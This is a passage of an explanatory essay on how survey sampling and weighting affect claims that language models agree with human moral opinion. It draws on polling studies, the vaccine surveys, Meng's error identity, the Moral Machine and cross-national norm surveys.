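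On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 points from the result. The median error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who must have been extremely rare on the platform, the estimate of Obama's share was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

The political characteristics probably accounted for much of the correction. Someone who voted for Obama in 2008 and calls himself a Democrat is likely to vote for Obama again, whether or not he plays video games. Xbox users may therefore have voted much like other people with the same combination of characteristics. The example with untypical non-graduates violated this condition. The sample's size also helped. If 7% of participants were women, the sample included about 24,000 women, while a sample of 300 with the same imbalance would include 21.

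The poll is weaker evidence about moral questions, because no record of past behaviour predicts opinions on euthanasia as well as a past vote predicts the next one. Wang and colleagues also did their analysis after the election, when they knew the result, although they used only population figures that were available beforehand.

### Which characteristics removed the most error

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Pew researchers Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how much the choice of weighting characteristics matters. They used more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in suppliers, collected in the summer of 2016, and compared the weighted results with 24 known population figures. Pew's own surveys use a probability panel, so it has a stake in how well weighting can correct opt-in samples.

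The researchers compared raking with two other methods and with combinations of them. Matching picks the respondent most similar to each person in a model of the population and discards the other respondents. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample and gives unlikely participants more weight. They applied every method twice, first with age, sex, race, education and region, then with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added.

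| Weighting | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Demographic characteristics | 7.6 |
| Demographic and political characteristics, best method | 6.0 |

The best weights removed only about 30% of the error. Adding the political characteristics reduced the error by an average of 1.4 points, while the more complex methods were never more than 0.3 points better than raking. The political characteristics helped most with measures of political engagement, such as voting and contacting officials. The average error on these was 22.3 points before weighting, about 19 with demographic weights, and 10.6 with both demographic and political weights.

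Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The samples had too many graduates but too few people with high incomes, and giving graduates less weight also reduced the share of people with high incomes. The same thing could happen in a moral survey. If a crowdworker sample has too many graduates and too few religious people, and its graduates are more religious than its other members, weighting by education alone would make the sample even less religious.

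Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for each survey question. A blog post in reply, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), accepts most of their findings but argues that complex methods can still improve accuracy because they let researchers adjust for more characteristics. The Xbox poll supports this. Raking could have adjusted for each of its eight characteristics separately, but it would have done little to improve estimates for small groups.

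In the same study, adding the political characteristics to the weights lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act from 51% to 46%, and for legal marijuana from 61% to 58%. The estimated share who thought the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72%. Shifts of 5 and 3 percentage points would change a model's score on a two-option question by 0.05 and 0.03. The true figures are unknown, so the shifts do not prove that the political weights made the estimates more accurate. Weighting to an outdated party balance could also hide a real change in opinion.

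### The vaccine surveys of 2021

US vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to check large surveys against official counts while the true figure was changing. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest, called the Facebook-hosted survey here, recruited people through Facebook. The Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey, and the news site Axios ran a much smaller one with the polling company Ipsos.

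| Survey | Typical number of answers | Error in May 2021, in points | Main weighting characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-hosted | 250,000 a week | 17 | Age, gender, state |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, and party in some rounds |

The official count may be slightly wrong because states report some doses late. If it were off by 5%, the errors would be 14 to 20 points for the Facebook-hosted survey, 11 to 17 for Household Pulse and 1 to 7 for Axios-Ipsos. Ranking the surveys by error would probably still give the same order.

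The largest error arose partly because the Facebook-hosted survey did not weight by education or race. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and the shares of Black and Asian adults were about half what they should have been. People without a degree were less likely to be vaccinated, so having too few of them raised the estimate.

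But Household Pulse weighted by education and race, and its error was almost as large. Its less educated participants may have been atypical, like the non-graduates in the worked example, and more willing to be vaccinated than other people with the same education. Bradley and colleagues suggest that politics contributed, since party was related to both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys. Neither large survey weighted by party. Household Pulse could also contact only the households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address, about 81% of the total.

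The Axios-Ipsos survey used a panel recruited from random postal addresses, and Ipsos supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. Its mix of education levels was close to the population's even before weighting. Weighting reduced its effective sample size by less than a fifth, compared with more than three quarters for Household Pulse. Axios-Ipsos was therefore accurate mainly because of how Ipsos recruited people, which left little for the weights to correct. The smaller survey's margin of error was also realistic, since its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The large surveys' narrow intervals almost always missed it.

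The organisers of the Facebook-hosted survey had warned against relying on its overall percentages and intended it for comparisons between places, times and groups. But its comparisons were also poor in March 2021, when its ranking of the states by vaccination rate correlated at only .31 with the CDC's. By May the correlation had risen to .78, although the survey's overall error had grown. A sample can therefore rank groups fairly well and still be badly wrong about all of them, but its users can't assume that the ranking is good.

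### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why a huge sample can be so inaccurate. The error of any unweighted sample average is exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the sample and the answer that person gives or would give. If vaccinated people are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the survey overstates vaccination. If taking part is unrelated to the answer, ρ is close to zero.

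The second factor measures quantity and depends on f, the share of the population in the sample. It is zero when everyone answers and grows as f shrinks, reaching about 10 when f is 1%.

The third factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and it measures how hard the average is to estimate. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one respondent is enough. On a yes-or-no question, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population is evenly divided.

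In Meng's example, the 2016 presidential election, a large online survey had a ρ of only about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. A sample of 1% of eligible voters with that ρ would contain 2.3 million people, and its error would be about −0.005 × 10 × 0.5, or −2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people typically has an error of the same size.

In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1 ÷ √N, where N is the size of the population. For 230 million eligible voters that is about 0.00007, and the value in the election survey was roughly 75 times as large. For the vaccine surveys, an error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people. Bradley and colleagues, who include Meng, estimate that by April 2021 the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook-hosted survey were only as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

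Recruiting more volunteers doesn't reduce the error if the new volunteers are the same kinds of people as the old ones. The second factor in the formula falls as f rises, but ρ rises by just enough to cancel the improvement. In Pew's 2018 study, for example, the average error after raking on both sets of characteristics was 6.3 points for samples of 2,000 and for samples of 8,000. The margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, so the larger samples seemed more precise but were no more accurate.

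Good weights improve an estimate by reducing ρ, but researchers can't check whether weights have done this for a moral opinion, because calculating ρ requires the true population average. The identity also assumes that the recorded answers are true, which matters for opinions that few people hold. When 3% of the population agrees with a statement, σ is about 0.17, so a given ρ causes only about a third as much error as on an evenly divided question. But bogus respondents distort rare opinions most. If a poll greatly overstates a rare opinion, the cause is therefore more likely to be false answers than who took part, and weighting is the wrong remedy.

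### What moral datasets would need

To reweight a moral dataset, a researcher needs each annotator's own answers and relevant characteristics, along with population figures for the same characteristics. The datasets behind the Delphi model mostly don't meet these requirements, and Fraser and colleagues found no record of annotators' politics for any of them. Pew's results suggest that politics and religion are the most important characteristics for a moral dataset to include.

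Population figures for those two characteristics are also harder to find. American government surveys measure education and income but not party, ideology or religion. Mercer and colleagues had to build an artificial population by combining census data with other surveys, which can have nonresponse bias of their own.

Even MRP requires strong assumptions when a whole group is missing from the sample. The raters of the moral foundations vignettes, for example, were all aged 18 to 40. To estimate the views of 70-year-olds from their ratings, researchers would have to assume either that 70-year-olds resemble younger people or that any trend with age among the raters continues from 40 to 70.

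Reweighting can also be unreliable when a group has too few people in the sample. About 7% of the 137 workers who wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101 were Black, or roughly ten people. At the average rate, they would have written about 20,000 rules, but increasing their weight to match the Black share of the population would still leave ten people representing tens of millions.

Majority labels cause a different problem because they discard the individual answers that weighting would adjust. Suppose five annotators judge an act, and the three with degrees call it acceptable while the two without call it wrong, so the label is "acceptable". In a population where 60% have no degree, weighting by education would reduce support for "acceptable" from 60% to 40% and reverse the label. This correction requires all five answers, and even then the result deserves little confidence because it relies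 on two people to represent everyone without a degree. Reweighting is more useful for datasets with dozens of raters per item, or for averages over many items.

### Aligning annotators with a population

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts survey weighting to the training of language models. In Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), researchers copy the labels of underrepresented annotators, without collecting new ones, until each group's share of the labels matches its share of the target population.

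They tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. From the real labels they simulated a population with two equally common types of people, one less likely and one more likely than average to find a tweet offensive. The balanced dataset had labels from six people of each type for each tweet. The unbalanced one kept labels from only three of the more easily offended type, and PAIR copied those three labels to restore the balance.

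Suppose 35% of the tolerant type and 75% of the easily offended type find a tweet offensive, and the population figure is 55%. With six tolerant annotators and three easily offended ones, the expected figure is (6 × 35 + 3 × 75) ÷ 9, or about 48%, and the majority label will often be wrong. Counting each easily offended annotator twice brings the expected figure back to 55%.

The researchers then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and measured the average gap between the probability it gave to "offensive" and the share of people who had chosen that label. For a question with two options, this gap equals 1 minus the opinion alignment score. Training on unbalanced labels widened the gap, and the increase was larger when the two types disagreed more. PAIR brought the gap back to about the level reached with balanced labels. Standard accuracy, which counts only whether the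 model picks the majority label, hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the bias and the improvement.

PAIR helped on the tweets that divided annotators most, where between 40% and 60% had chosen the label. Contested moral questions are more like those tweets than like clear cases. PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which few annotators reported.

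The simulation favoured the method, however, because annotators differed systematically only by type, and the researchers knew everyone's type. The three annotators whose labels they copied were therefore typical of their group, as in the version of the worked example where weighting succeeds. Real annotators may be unlike the rest of their group or misreport who they are, and copying their labels would then copy the error. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used are related to the labels.

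Another approach is to balance the annotators themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that includes subsets of annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. In India, men made up 69% of all annotators but 54% of the balanced subset. Balancing avoids very large weights, but these subsets have the same limits as a quota-matched sample because they were not balanced by education or politics.

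*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) combines recruitment by group with a form of MRP. The three researchers, who all work for Prolific, had 23,404 Prolific users in the United States and Britain each talk to two unnamed chatbots at once and choose the better one. Their statistical model gives each of 28 chatbots an overall score, adjusts it for the participants' age, ethnicity and politics, and weights the adjustments to match the population. Neither country's census asks about party, so the population figures for politics must have come from another source.

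Chatbot rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A ranking based on young volunteers would have misrepresented older users' preferences. Weighting by age can correct the average here because the sample includes many people over 55.

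The weights don't cover education, gender or religion, and they can't make Prolific users resemble people who would never join Prolific. The study also measured which chatbot people preferred, not whether they shared its moral views. When Petrova and colleagues asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. Most participants had only asked for information, so their conversations gave them little reason to judge either chatbot's ethics.

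## From American samples to humanity: the Global Study of Everyday Norms and the Moral Machine

Weighting an American sample, even perfectly, can only make it resemble the American population. Researchers who find that a model agrees with American crowdworkers often write that it agrees with "people" or "humans". This assumes that the workers are representative of Americans and that Americans are representative of humanity. The second assumption can be false even when the first is true, and many of the datasets that could test it rely on students and volunteers.

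### The WEIRD argument

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They argued that psychology relies too heavily on such people, which is a problem because they are unusual by world standards. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) summarise research finding that WEIRD people tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers, less deferential to authority and less loyal to their local groups, differences that bear directly on moral judgment.

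Atari and colleagues, who include Henrich, applied the argument to language models. They gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults, mostly face to face in their homes. They compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. For each country, they correlated people's average answers with GPT's across the questions, then checked whether the correlation was lower for countries culturally more distant from the United States.

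The measure of distance, which other researchers had calculated, resembles one that geneticists use to compare populations:

cultural distance = variation between two countries ÷ total variation in both together

On a yes-or-no question, if 80% of one country and 60% of another say yes, the distance between the two countries is about 0.05. If the shares are 80% and 20%, it is 0.36. The full measure combines many questions.

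Across the 49 countries with a known cultural distance, similarity to GPT correlated with that distance at −.70. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. In some respects GPT resembled no country, so it is only approximately true that it answers like an American.

The −.70 correlation is less independent than it seems, because the distances also come from the World Values Survey. If GPT's answers roughly match Americans' answers, its similarity to other countries must fall as their answers diverge from American ones. The correlation confirms that GPT was closer to Americans than to most others, but does not show why. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85 each). Atari and colleagues suspect the cause is training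 text written mostly by WEIRD people, but their study did not test this.

A later study asked models to predict other people's values rather than state their own. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Atari and three colleagues compared the models' estimates with questionnaires from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries held moral concerns and underestimated how strongly people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia did. The pattern remained when the researchers used local languages.

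The human data came from an online sample that the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but it may still contain too many educated people. People in some countries may also choose high ratings more readily whatever the statement, which would make them seem to care more about every moral concern and make the models' estimates for them look too low. The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemini, are no longer current.

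### Ninety societies and many students

The Global Study of Everyday Norms covers more societies and supplies the human data for a test of newer models. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports that local researchers recruited 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. They found participants through email, social media and survey companies, and compensated some of them with money, vouchers or course credit. The average age was 27. Students made up 55% of the sample and non-students 23.5%, or about 70% and 30% of those whose status is known.

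Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing or eating, would be in ten situations, such as a funeral, a library or a job interview. The scale ran from −2.5 to 2.5. Each person rated only some of the 150 combinations, and a typical society had about 54 ratings per combination.

In countries where most young people go to university, students differ from other adults mainly in age, but where few do, students are also likely to be richer, more urban and more exposed to foreign media. If students around the world resemble one another more than their countries' populations do, a survey of students will make societies look more similar than they are.

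There are no official figures on how acceptable people find behaviour such as singing on a bus, so the survey's organisers could not check their ratings against any. But they had also asked about values that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study measure in representative samples, and they compared their country averages for those values with the averages from those two surveys.

| Subject | Societies compared | Correlation with representative surveys |
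|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality | 73 | .73 |
| Equality of men and women | 70 | .74 |
| Belief in God | 74 | .85 |

These are good results for samples that consist largely of students. Countries whose students are religious also tend to have religious populations, so the samples preserve much of the order of the countries. But the correlation for belief in God would be just as high if students everywhere were 20 points less religious than other adults.

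The check is also indirect. Countries differ so widely in religious belief that even a fairly inaccurate sample can rank them well. If they differ less in everyday norms, the same errors will make the ranking less accurate. Suppose the samples' errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. If countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 1, the samples correlate with them at .86, but if that standard deviation is 0.4, the correlation is only .55. The high figure for belief in God therefore can't be assumed to hold for opinions about eating in a library.

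### What four recent models knew about the norms

Earlier research had found that models estimate American everyday norms more accurately than most human participants do. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to predict each society's average ratings and found that this accuracy did not extend to the differences between countries.

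| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Average correlation across societies | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | 0.85 |

The first column shows that the models understated the differences between societies. The second shows that they often failed to identify which societies were stricter about a particular behaviour. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. Prompts in local languages helped only modestly.

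When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The ratings were less close to those of the actual American participants, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies, depending on the model.

It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the human sample. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that their reference consists of unweighted convenience samples, and they tested the most obvious possible cause, the university students in those samples. They asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of students instead of people in general, and compared its answers with the students' ratings alone. The average correlation across societies was .30, barely above the .28 from the original prompt.

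They also found that the averages for students and for the full samples correlated at .98. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because students supplied most of the answers in the full samples. If students make up 70% of a sample, the two averages would correlate at about .98 even if students and non-students correlated at only .77 across societies. A separate comparison in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found no significant difference between students and non-students in how they ranked individual rights against loyalty, authority and purity. This is more direct evidence, though the non-students were also volunteers.

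Careless answers may be a bigger problem than student status. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants (61%) passed the attention checks, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. Failing a check doesn't prove that someone answered at random, but random answers would create false differences between countries. Suppose careful people in two societies both rate an act at −2. If 10% of one sample and 40% of the other answer at random, the averages become −1.8 and −1.2. A model that correctly estimates −2 for both would appear to miss a 0.6-point difference.

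Eriksson and colleagues corrected for chance variation among participants, but that correction does not remove a consistent difference in carelessness. Random answers are also consistent with their finding that models' ratings varied more from act to act than people's did. Repeating the comparison with only the participants who passed the checks would show how much careless answers affect the results. If students resemble one another across countries, the error is in the opposite direction, and the models underestimate cultural differences by more than the table shows.

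These doubts are more about the size of the models' errors than about whether the errors exist. Every model reproduced less than half of the measured differences between societies, and careless answers would have to explain most of those differences to erase that result. The evidence that models rank societies poorly is weaker, because errors in the samples would lower even a perfect model's correlation.

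### Who played the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine had far more participants than a typical survey, but they were self-selected. It was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session contained 13 dilemmas, which varied in nine features, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk.

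The results are reported as an effect for each of these features. The effect for age was 0.49, meaning that visitors spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one. Since they had to spare one or the other, they spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

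The Moral Machine's users are a poor sample of humanity, though they may be a useful one for a car manufacturer. About a quarter of them gave usable information about themselves, and only 27% of these were women. Most of those who completed the optional survey were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. Awad and colleagues suggest that the sample may represent people who use the internet and are interested in driverless cars.

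To test for skew, the researchers compared men with women, older with younger users, and religious with nonreligious users. All these groups favoured the same side on all nine features, although the strength of their preferences differed. The results also changed little when the researchers used only each person's first complete session, so repeat players do not explain them.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" also post-stratified the American users who had filled in the survey. It divided the US population into 300 combinations of age, sex, income and education, and had users in 280 of them. The missing combinations covered less than 4% of the population. After weighting, only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed direction or rank.

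This is reassuring about what most Americans would prefer in these dilemmas. But the weights did not account for religion or politics, and the analysis assumes that players resemble other Americans with the same characteristics, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They did not repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries in their comparison, where internet users may be less typical of the population.

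"The Moral Machine Experiment" found that the further a country was culturally from the United States, the more its visitors' preferences tended to differ from those of American visitors (a correlation of .49). Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the data contain information about national differences. As with the student samples, a plausible order of countries doesn't show that each country's figures are right.

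The Moral Machine's questions may have shaped the answers more than its sample did. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the format, which forces a choice between two groups. When questions allowed equal treatment, people largely preferred it. A representative sample would not correct this, because its members would face the same forced choice.

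### What a distance from the Moral Machine measures

Studies of language models treat the published effects as the human answer. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models thousands of similar dilemmas and calculated the same nine effects for each. They then combined the differences into one number:

distance = √(sum of squared differences between the model's nine effects and people's)

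Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were generally closer to human judgments. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but two features of the method affect the results for any model.

First, like the opinion alignment score, it penalises models for being consistent. GPT-4 spared the larger group almost every time, an effect above 0.9. The human effect was about 0.6, partly because people disagree with one another.

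The human effects also combine all visitors, so countries with more traffic count for more. Preferences differed between regions. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Muslim countries and stronger in a group that included Latin America and France. Later versions of GPT-3.5 hardly took age into account, so on age they would look more like people if the first group were the reference and less like people if the second were.

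### National surveys and multi-country feedback

Surveys with random samples in many countries avoid some of these problems. GlobalOpinionQA, which Anthropic researchers released in 2023, combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. It works much like OpinionQA, except that researchers compare a model's answers with those of whole countries. The dataset lacks answers to some questions from some countries, so a model's scores for two countries may be based on questions about different subjects.

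In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to test whether a model's moral judgments change with the language of the question. They asked GPT-4o-mini, in each country's survey languages, how justifiable acts such as tax cheating, abortion and political violence are. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires.

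The model's answers varied with language, but they did not reliably move towards those of the people who speak it. Agreement was highest for English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also made WEIRD and other countries look more alike than they are, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery, fare dodging and tax cheating almost equally in every language, and more severely than people did. But on political violence, it was generally more permissive than people, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs did. One average score across all subjects would hide these opposite errors. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

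Social desirability bias could affect these results too. If people hide from interviewers that they tolerate some bribery, the model's severity is further from public opinion than Vicario and colleagues measured.

Two other datasets record which chatbot replies people in different countries prefer. PRISM, released in 2024, recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific, an average of 20 per country. It includes quota-matched samples for Britain and the United States, but its samples from most other countries are too small to be representative, and many of those participants are unusual in their countries because they speak English. Community Alignment, the dataset with balanced subsets from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recruited many more annotators but in only five countries.

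PRISM is therefore better for finding out whether preferences vary around the world, and Community Alignment is better for estimating preferences in a particular country. Neither directly measures what people consider right or wrong, nor does Prolific's ranking of chatbots.

### One country well or many countries roughly

A researcher with a fixed budget may have to choose between an excellent sample of Americans and rough samples from many countries. The choice that better reflects world opinion depends on whether countries differ more from one another than the rough samples differ from the populations they were drawn from.

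Suppose 60% of Americans and 35% of the world's adults accept some act. A perfectly representative American sample would miss the world figure by 25 points. Student samples from every country would miss it by only 10 points if each overstated acceptance by 10. But suppose 95% of Americans and 93% of the world's adults condemn another act. The American sample would then be off by 2 points, while rough samples from every country would be off by 5 if careless answers reduced condemnation by that much.

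Recruiting in more countries helps only when the errors in different countries go in different directions, because it does not remove an error that all the samples share.

A sample from one country may be enough to learn roughly how people rank many everyday acts by acceptability. The Global Study of Everyday Norms found that ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, so people nearly everywhere consider shouting at a funeral worse than talking in a park. The Indian relabelling of ETHICS likewise found broad agreement on clear-cut cases. But countries disagree so strongly about divorce, abortion and homosexuality that even a flawless American sample would be a poor guide to world opinion on them. For such subjects, researchers need samples from many countries, preferably random samples like the ISSP's.

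Rough samples also support some claims better than others. If student samples in 90 societies all reject an act that a model accepts, the disagreement is probably real. But if the model is 5 points closer to one country than to another, differences in recruitment could easily explain the gap.

### Counting countries or counting people

Even with good samples from every country, researchers would still have to choose how to combine them. Suppose the world consists of two countries. Country A has 10 million people, of whom 80% accept some act. Country B has 90 million, of whom 30% accept it. A website collects answers from both, but 90% of its visitors come from A.

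| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count visitors equally | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Count countries equally | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Count people equally | 10% | 90% | 35% |

The majority accepts the act under the first two methods and rejects it under the third, although every sample is accurate. The choice of method can also reverse a ranking of models. A model that accepts the act 50% of the time has an opinion alignment score of 0.95 when countries count equally and 0.85 when people count equally. A model that accepts it 40% of the time has scores of 0.85 and 0.95, respectively.

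The Moral Machine's overall figures count every visitor equally. This method is the hardest to defend as a measure of world opinion, because the result depends on where the website became popular. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Counting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as China, and weighting them by population lets a few countries dominate.

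The right choice depends on the claim. We need to count people equally to show that a model agrees with most people in the world, but we need a separate score for each country to show that it works about as well in every country. An average can't replace those scores, because a model that accepts the act 55% of the time would score a perfect 1 against the equal-country average while being 25 points away from the public in both countries.
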